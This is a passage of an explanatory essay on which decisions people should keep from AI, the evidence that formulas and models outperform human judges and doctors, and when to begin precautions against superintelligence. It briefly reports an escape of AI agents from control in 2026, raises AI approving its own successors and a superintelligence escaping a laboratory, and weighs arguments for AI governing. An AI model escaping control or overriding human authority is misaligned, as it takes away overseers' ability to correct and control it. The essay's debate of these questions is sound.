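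Apart from those weapons, the declaration names almost no decisions that AI may never make. It allows AI to do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and therapists, but says AI should meet the same duties of care and confidentiality. Weizenbaum would not have let AI give therapy at all. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with the declaration, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, to fast and lightly regulated AI. The poll offered only those two packages, so it doesn't show which decisions voters would keep for humans even if AI could make them better than people do.

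### Five tests for a decision

The arguments give five reasons to reserve a decision for people: nobody could undo it, it affects a great many people, it depends more on values than on facts, it gives power over a particular person, or it determines whether people can still change AI or switch it off.

Irreversibility works better as a test if it is defined narrowly, to cover only grave losses such as deaths. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to reject projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. According to Stephen Downes, his example was automatic speech recognition. His fear that governments would use it to eavesdrop was reasonable, but the same technology now provides captions for deaf people. Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research would fail Weizenbaum's test.

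The test about values comes from Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding, which a program can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgment. SSRC's guide to Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains the distinction. Most important decisions involve both deciding and choosing.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | How many people does it affect? | Which part depends on values? | Does it give power over a person? | Does it affect control of AI? |
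|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No | Up to billions | Whether any attack justifies the deaths | Yes, to kill | No |
| Lethal targeting | No | Few per strike, many if armies automate it | How many civilian deaths a target is worth | Yes, to kill | No |
| Criminal sentencing | Partly, by early release | One defendant, plus victims and families | What the offender deserves | Yes, to punish | No |
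| End-of-life care | Not once the patient has died | One patient and a family | What makes life worth living for this patient | Yes, unless the patient decides | No |
| Making law | Usually, by repeal | A whole country | Most of it | Yes, over everyone | Yes, if the law covers AI |
| Approving the next AI model | Perhaps not | Possibly everyone | How much risk to accept | Only indirectly | Yes |

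A nuclear launch meets nearly every test, which helps to explain why people who disagree about much else want a human to make that decision. The other rows are harder to judge because the answer depends on which test matters most. If it is irreversibility, the case for keeping end-of-life decisions human is stronger than the case for lawmaking, because a parliament can repeal a bad law but nobody can reverse a patient's death. If it is scale, the case for lawmaking is stronger, because a law affects many more people.

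Even for nuclear weapons, the tests can conflict. The irreversibility test favors a machine that could block a launch but never order one, because a president could usually repeat a wrongly blocked order, while nobody could recall the missiles. But if the president couldn't override the machine, control of the country's defense would pass from an elected leader to a system that voters couldn't remove.

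The test about values suggests that AI should supply the facts and a person should make the choice. In end-of-life care, an AI system could estimate a patient's chance of recovery, and the family could decide whether that chance justified another month on a ventilator. This division is sensible, but it can leave the person very little to decide. If a family would continue treatment at a 20% chance and stop at 1%, the AI's estimate in effect determines what they do.

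Keeping a decision human also leaves open which human should decide. A patient might write in her living will that, if she loses consciousness, an AI system that knows her well should choose her treatment instead of her quarreling children. Keeping the decision human would then mean overruling her about her own life. Respect for her dignity seems to favor letting the AI system decide, but Weizenbaum's objection would still rule that out.

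If AI systems approved their own successors, people could lose the means to take back every other decision in the table. Approving a new model is easy to overlook because it doesn't directly kill or punish anyone, and a rule focused on weapons and courts would leave it out. Human approval would be a weak safeguard if the people responsible relied entirely on AI to test the model and interpret the results.

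These tests are most likely to miss small decisions. An appeal against a parking fine is reversible, affects one driver and has no bearing on who controls AI, so a city could reasonably let a machine handle it. The same is true of a building permit, a school place or a tax refund. A law that reserved only the six decisions in the table would let a government hand all of these to machines, until most people's dealings with the state no longer involved another person.

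## The case for letting AI decide where it decides better

Other people would give each decision, whether the parking appeal, the antibiotic or the prison sentence, to whichever makes it better, the human or the AI. Their argument starts with the people whom human decisions harm. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 patients with a blood infection die when doctors choose the antibiotic, and that 15 would die if an AI system chose it. A hospital that leaves the choice to doctors loses five patients per thousand whom it could have saved. On this view, the families of those five have a complaint at least as serious as that of a patient who wanted a person to decide, so anyone who insists on a human decision maker has to justify the extra deaths, errors or injustice.

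The United States, China and the European Union have all endorsed a right to have a person review important decisions by algorithms, according to *The right to human decision*. Critics reply that human reviewers also make mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out that individual appeals might increase the number of errors. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, also worries that such a right could block improvements as machines get better, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains.

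### Formulas against experts

The argument is older than AI. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He listed 21 factors, such as a man's age and whether he had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favorable one. Recht (2025) describes the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess's method was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe to release, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Among the men marked as likely violators, it was correct for 51%, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists.

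In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of predictions made by experts and by statistical formulas from the same data. The formulas were seldom less accurate and often much more accurate. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons. Formulas were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, and the two were about equal in 48%. Experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

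Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from scoring people on their average. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will commit another crime. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. Lower is better. A formula that gives everyone a 30% chance scores

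0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

A psychiatrist who gave half the men 10% and the other half 50%, but couldn't really tell them apart, would score 0.25. To do better than the formula, she has to notice something that isn't in the records and be right about it often enough.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes spot an exception that a formula misses. His example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. But Meehl also wanted to count how often experts are right when they believe they have found an exception, and to ignore their judgment if the formula still has the better record.

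His finding applies to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. He thought open-ended problems still needed an expert, and he never proposed getting rid of clinicians. Machines can read far more now than in 1954, including a doctor's notes, so the finding may apply to many more decisions.

### The New York bail study

In New York City, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on how likely the defendant is to fail to return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model to predict that risk from the records of people arrested between 2008 and 2013. About 758,000 of those people's cases involved a release decision.

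Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues also couldn't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because a judge might have seen something that the records left out, such as a gang tattoo. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

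They estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The model could do this while reducing racial disparities. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), highlights the study's finding that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor.

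These gains come from a simulation. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, analyzed the same cases but allowed for almost any private information a judge might have had. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges still made systematic mistakes, assuming the researchers correctly identified which facts affected the judges' preferences. A statistical rule did at least as well as those judges. When the rule replaced every judge, whether it did better depended on how bad one considered jailing people compared with missed court dates.

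A simpler tool did badly in a real court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have been worse, largely because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the better decision maker should decide, then the judge should keep making bail decisions in Wisconsin, even if the model would make better ones in New York.

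### Noise and bias

Human judgment also varies from one person to the next. In a 1974 experiment, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that sentences in one case ranged from three years in prison to 20. At least six judges gave 15 years or more, and at least six gave five or less. In 16 of the 20 representative cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

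Researchers call this unwanted variation "noise". Removing a few harsh judges would not have helped much, because almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others. Parole would have reduced the differences, but in the case with the widest range, the wait before a prisoner could seek parole still varied from one year to six years and eight months.

A machine could give every defendant with the same file the same sentence. This consistency is valuable only if the sentence is reasonable, because giving them all 20 years would also be consistent.

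Bias is consistent error in one direction. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those who were jailed. Judges released white defendants more often. About two thirds of that gap came from judges treating white and Black defendants of similar risk differently, and the rest came from differences in risk. A model trained on biased records can learn the same bias, but engineers can test it on thousands of cases and adjust it, which is hard to do with a few hundred judges.

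### The expected-cost rule

On this view, a decision should go to whichever decision maker's errors would do the least total harm, which is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm of each. Errors that nobody can reverse should be counted separately because they usually do far more harm.

Suppose a hospital system treats 100,000 infections a year, and a recoverable error, such as a drug that doesn't work and has to be replaced, costs $2,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

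| Who decides | Recoverable errors | Their cost | Irreversible errors | Total if each irreversible error costs $1 million | Total at $2 million | Total at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 10,000 | $20 million | 4 | $24 million | $28 million | $60 million |
| AI alone | 6,000 | $12 million | 5 | $17 million | $22 million | $62 million |
| AI recommends, doctor approves | 8,000 | $16 million | 3 | $19 million | $22 million | $46 million |

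In this example, doctors overrule some good recommendations, so the two together make more recoverable errors than the AI alone. But they also catch a few rare disasters, such as an allergy missing from the patient's file. The AI alone is best until the cost of an irreversible error reaches

$2,000 × (8,000 − 6,000) / (5 − 3) = $2 million

If an irreversible error would cost more than $2 million, a doctor should approve each prescription. Above $8 million, even the doctor alone does better than the AI alone. A hospital might put the cost of permanent hearing loss, which some antibiotics cause, below $2 million and let the AI decide. It would probably want the doctor involved if the error were a death.

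The answer changes only because the AI makes more irreversible errors. If it made two instead of five, it would be the best choice however bad such an error was. Under this rule, high stakes alone are not a reason to leave a decision to humans, which conflicts with the view that people should keep irreversible decisions for themselves.

The rule is hardest to apply when irreversible errors matter most. Even if the hospital system tested each arrangement on 100,000 patients, chance could easily make the one that causes five deaths look safer than the one that causes three. For a nuclear launch, there is no track record from which to estimate an error rate. An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. Five deaths every year and a faulty update that kills 100 people once in 20 years have the same average, but many people would pay extra to avoid the second.

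### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human approval is least reliable in war, where people most want it. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one can consider how it is moving and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is guessing under stress.

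Anyone deciding whether to fire has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders and political leaders to set that balance in advance. In the hospital example, they would decide whether an irreversible error counts as $1 million or $10 million. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks, but would not approve each attack.

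Santoro also responds to Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and they could judge engineers, buyers and commanders the same way. An engineer who ignored a known flaw would be to blame, while one who followed sound procedures might not be. Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, as is already true when a soldier makes an honest mistake.

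Santoro is less convincing about unfamiliar situations. He argues that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a soldier in a hurry is unlikely to do better. But a soldier who doesn't understand what he is seeing can hold his fire, while a machine would do so only if its designers had built it to detect situations it can't interpret. He also assumes that the operator has no more information than the machine, and he offers no data on how often human overrides help.

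### Superintelligence and government

If AI should choose antibiotics because it chooses them better, the same reasoning seems to apply to budgets and treaties. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at economics, diplomacy and predicting the effects of a law. If it were aligned, it would not take bribes or sacrifice long-term welfare to win an election. Human governments have started disastrous wars and caused famines, so anyone who insists on human rule has to justify the disasters that a better ruler would avoid. In the milder version of this argument, elected leaders keep their formal powers and follow the system's advice, while in the stronger version the system itself governs.

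*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers when it is rational to defer to an AI that is more accurate than human experts. It warns that irrational skepticism can lead people to reject better judgments, but it recommends treating the AI's answer as one reason among others, to be weighed with everything else a person knows. That makes sense for a doctor who has information about her patient that the AI lacks. But a finance minister's own knowledge might add so little to a superintelligence's advice that weighing all the evidence would nearly always mean following that advice.

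The case for letting AI decide depends heavily on the assumption that the superintelligence is aligned. Unlike a hospital testing an antibiotic program, a country cannot run its economy twice to see whether people or AI manage it better. Even perfect predictions would not settle how to weigh retired people's losses from a pension cut against taxpayers' gains. Supporters of rule by superintelligence could reply that an aligned system would understand people's values and balance them more fairly than a legislature. The people who lost out would have to trust that it had done so, and Danaher would object that being right does not give anyone the authority to rule them.

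### Who defines "better", and for how long

The expected-cost rule needs a measure of success, and the choice of measure can decide the result. Recht points out that patients care more about their own treatment than about the hospital's average. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what people can quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Bail is an unusually easy case because court records show whether a released defendant came back, whereas nothing that happens later can show that seven years was the right sentence for a robbery.

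Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will commit another crime, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a model flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, so its error rates are equal. It flags 50 people in the first group, and 40 of them (80%) reoffend. It flags 32 in the second, and 16 of them (50%) reoffend, so a warning is less reliable for the second group. Adjusting the model to make its warnings equally reliable would make its error rates unequal. Human judges face the same conflict, usually without saying how they resolve it, while a model's designers can publish their choice so that others can challenge it.

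A model can become less accurate when conditions change. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years. New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so a model trained on earlier cases might no longer work well there. Supporters of the rule would keep testing the AI and return the decision to humans if it started deciding worse than humans do.

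Those tests could mislead the hospital if its doctors lost their skills through lack of practice. Suppose the AI's recoverable errors rose from 6,000 to 11,000 a year, while out-of-practice doctors would now make 14,000. The AI would still outperform the doctors, but patients would be worse off than before the handover, when doctors made 10,000. The hospital could guard against this by comparing the AI with the doctors' original record and paying some doctors to keep practicing. When an irreversible error costs $1 million, however, the AI alone is only $2 million cheaper than the AI and doctor together, so spending more than that to preserve the doctors' skills would make the AI alone the more expensive option.

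## Whether a distant arrival date weakens the case for acting now

There can be reason to take precautions against superintelligence now even if it seems far off, because some precautions take a long time to put in place and forecasts can be wrong. Some people who accept that superintelligence could be dangerous still see no reason to restrict it yet, because they think it is decades or centuries away. Precautions taken that early might be wasted on a technology nobody understands.

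### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who was then chief scientist at Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that dangerous AI is too distant to work on now. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports him saying that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses.

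Ng had technical reasons for thinking the danger was distant. At the time, most useful AI learned from examples people had labeled. Translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data but thought nobody could predict when it would come. It came within a few years, and today's leading models do most of their learning from unlabeled text. Ng had correctly identified what was missing, but he could infer very little from that about how long it would take to find.

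Stuart Russell replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had discovered a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because nobody could say how long it would take to build. When to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on the arrival date. Russell also thought Ng's comparison with Mars was a poor one, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies put enormous resources into more capable AI. He instead compared AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

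Russell's asteroid analogy makes early action look easier than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers would know what they had to deflect, but nobody still knows how a superintelligence would work. Russell's argument is strong for research that might take decades, but weaker for measures that governments could adopt in a few months, because they could adopt those later.

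### No fire alarm

Ng's argument depends on people noticing when the danger is getting close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that they won't, or at least won't agree about it. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

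Yudkowsky thinks people ignore smoke more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no event to do the same for AI, because someone can always argue that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many people concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

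He also thought that experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced the first one. Both men expected too little progress, but Good expected too much when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. These examples show that such predictions are unreliable, not that they are usually too late.

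At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and within months it rose to about 70%.

Surveys can be just as unreliable. In one from 2017, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, who were asked about automating every occupation, gave 121 years. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later. That explanation makes the researchers look less confused, but a date that depends so much on the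 preceding questions is a poor basis for policy.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that "canaries", early achievements that would show human-level AI was approaching, will give enough warning. A reply on an online forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that these signs might appear too late. Five years' warning is enough time for a precaution that takes two years, but not for one that takes fifteen.

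The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was the closest thing yet to an alarm. It helped persuade Amodei, but even he noted that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Events can evidently persuade some people to act, but Yudkowsky predicted that they would not persuade everyone, and so far he has been right. He concluded, as quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that people who wait for certainty will at best act when it is too late to help much.

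### How unlikely a danger has to be

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 usually still allows a small chance that it arrives in 2035. Whether that chance matters depends on how bad the result could be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposed the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing.

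Price borrowed his examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases the burden of proof is uneven because one mistake is worse than the other. Price concluded that setting aside the risk of extinction requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously does.

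Price also tried to say how safe AI should be. The managers of the space shuttle aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster on each flight, while their engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. In 1986 the *Challenger* exploded and killed its crew, after managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggested the standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He called even that a very crude upper limit. The 10% chance that many AI researchers give is a million times higher.

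Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a danger that is probably distant, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up to avoid it. Eight billion people is more than a billion times a shuttle crew of seven. If the acceptable risk shrank in proportion, the shuttle managers' target would become about 1 in 100 trillion, and nobody could show that any important new technology met it. The rule is also not enough when the precaution is itself dangerous, a problem Sunstein's principles address.

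### How long precautions take

An illustration shows how the date and the lead time combine. Lead time is the number of years a precaution needs between the decision to start and the day it works. Suppose that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving every year, and that the median arrival is 24 years away, so there is an even chance that it comes within 24 years. The yearly chance is then about 2.8%, and the chance that it arrives within t years is

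1 − 2^(−t/24)

Suppose that an international inspection system takes 15 years to set up. If governments start today, the chance that superintelligence arrives before the system is ready is 1 − 2^(−15/24), or 35%. If they start in ten years, the system will not be ready for 25 years, and the chance rises to 51%. There is a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives during the ten-year wait. If it doesn't, governments still face the same 35% risk while they build the system.

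| Median arrival | Chance that the precaution comes too late if begun now | If begun in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 88% | 97% |
| 24 years | 35% | 51% |
| 50 years | 19% | 29% |
| 100 years | 10% | 16% |
| 300 years | 3% | 6% |

A distant arrival date weakens the case for starting now. If Ng is right in guessing that superintelligence is hundreds of years away, waiting ten years adds only two or three percentage points of risk. If it is 24 years away, the same wait adds 16 points. A very near date also weakens the case for this precaution, because the precaution would probably come too late and governments would do better to look for a faster one.

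If the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving stays constant, the expected wait never gets shorter. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, the median arrival would still be 24 years away on the day before superintelligence arrived. A government that promised to start its 15-year program when the median was 15 years away would never start.

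In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, 24 years away, if it comes this century at all. Assuming it does, the experts put a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Interpolating between these dates gives a 30% chance that AGI would arrive before a precaution that takes 15 years was ready if work began now, and 52% if governments waited ten years. The experts also saw a 20% chance that AGI would not come before 2100, which lowers the two figures to 24% and 41%. Superintelligence might take years longer than AGI, which would lower them further, but waiting would still add substantially to the risk.

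Discounting shrinks a distant harm but does not remove it. At Bostrom's rate of 3% a year, a harm 24 years away counts for 1/1.03^24, or 49%, as much as the same harm today. The 800 million expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction would count as about 390 million, or as about 40 million if they were a century away. Discounting also gives a reason to delay, since paying for a $100 billion program ten years later saves about $26 billion in today's terms. That saving is tiny compared with the harm if the program would make extinction noticeably less likely.

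### How far apart the forecasts are

The choice of 24 years is open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median arrival date of 2047.

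The leaders of AI companies write as if they have much less time. In September 2026, Amodei gave no date for superintelligence, but he hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He also thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Somebody who expected those critical levels in 2050 would have little reason to slow down in 2026 to gain a year or two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates slightly earlier.

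*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

One recent result suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A single benchmark is weak evidence about a date as distant as 2050.

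Company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, and Yudkowsky would give their knowledge more weight because progress depends on the people who know the most. But they also have products to sell, and investors pay more for a company that seems close to a breakthrough. Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either, since Fermi knew as much about uranium as anyone and was wrong. The median expert forecast may be too late, but the companies' confidence doesn't show by how much.

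Someone unsure which forecast to believe might give equal weight to one with a median of 24 years and one with a median of four. A precaution that takes 15 years, if begun now, would then have a 64% chance of coming too late, while one that takes three years would have a 24% chance. Disagreement about the date is therefore a reason to favor quick precautions and to look for ways to speed up slow ones.

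### Waiting to learn more

Two papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard when people expect to learn more later. Suppose a government could build a dam worth $100 million in a canyon. Left as it is, the canyon is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $160 million, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is $90 million, so building now gains $10 million on average.

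If the government waits and the canyon turns out to be worth $20 million, it builds the dam a year late, loses perhaps $5 million to the delay, and still gains $75 million. If the canyon turns out to be worth $160 million, the government leaves it alone. The average gain from waiting is $37.5 million, which is $27.5 million more than from building now. That difference is the option value of not building yet.

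Supporters of restrictions argue that people could lift a restriction later but might not be able to undo superintelligence. This is a reason to wait only if people learn something useful during the delay. The argument also treats waiting as reversible, which is only partly true. Nobody can bring back people who die during the delay for lack of a cure that superintelligence might have found, and a temporary ban may be hard to end.

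Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the industries that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. An industry should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if it gets stuck

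Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it exists, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20%, 5% and 50%, so their product is 0.5%. The first industries should therefore switch only if a year's gain is more than 0.5% of everything they would lose by being unable to switch back.

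Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. The estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years, and to about 3% after 40. Industries with little potential for harm should adopt the technology first, and the riskiest should adopt it last. In the example, AI raises the new technology's growth rate from 2% a year to 2.6%, and the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If the growth rate is 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

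In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

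Unregulated companies would adopt AI too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax the use of AI, or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until it had proved fairly safe. Their model fits hospitals and banks better than superintelligence. A hospital that avoids a harmful program avoids most of its harm, but a superintelligence that escaped one laboratory's control could endanger people who had never adopted it.

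The model also assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asked what happens if they can learn only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 40% chance that it also does 3 units of harm. Trying it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But the trial shows whether the harm is real. If it is, people stop, and if it isn't, they gain another 1. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 on average, and the two periods together are worth 0.4.

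If people could not stop after discovering the harm, the second period would also lose 0.2 on average, and the whole trial would lose 0.4. Gans compared how fast people should adopt AI in each situation with how fast they should adopt it if they could learn nothing.

| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from real use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks beneficial overall, possibly faster if it looks harmful |
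| They learn in the laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks beneficial overall, no change if it looks harmful |

The least intuitive case is the one where AI looks harmful and people cannot reverse it. Someone who would otherwise never use AI might try a little, because a good result could justify using more. That is sensible for a school worried about cheating, which can limit the trial to one class, but it would be reckless with a system that might kill everyone the first time it ran.

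Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not extinction, and many uses of today's AI are reversible. His results support releasing a program that recommends antibiotics and watching what happens, while Acemoglu and Lensman's support more caution about a system that nobody could switch off. A government could accept both sets of results if it could tell in advance which kind of system it was dealing with.

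### How much to spend

Governments can also spend money on safety without slowing AI development. In 2025 Charles Jones asked how much they should spend. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5 and 6% of output a year.

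That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. In the main example of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. If the danger is ten years away, the best level of spending is still 15.8% of output a year. That figure gives no weight to future generations, and counting one as large as the present generation raises it to 29.5%.

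In Jones's model, a more distant danger lowers the amount worth spending each year to reduce it but raises the total. If the danger is 20 years away, the yearly amount is 10.2% of output, which adds up to about two years' worth of output. If it is ten years away, the total is 1.6 years' worth. The total is higher for the more distant danger because the spending has more time to reduce it.

Nobody knows the real values, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. With the other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

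The weakest input in this model is the effectiveness of the spending, for which Jones assumed a range. No study has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. One percent of US output is almost $300 billion a year, far more than a small research field could use well at short notice, so the better conclusion is that spending should grow quickly for as long as it produces results. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

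### The best case for waiting

The strongest argument for waiting is that people may not yet know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A law based on Ng's description of AI in 2015 might have regulated labeled datasets, which would have had little effect on today's models. A limit on pretraining alone would have missed the gains companies later made with reinforcement learning. Early rules also create offices and industries with an interest in keeping them, so a bad rule can last long after people recognize its faults.

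Amodei makes a related argument about research. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thinks a pause then made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, nor deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent. Using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom's timing model supports a late pause for much the same reason.

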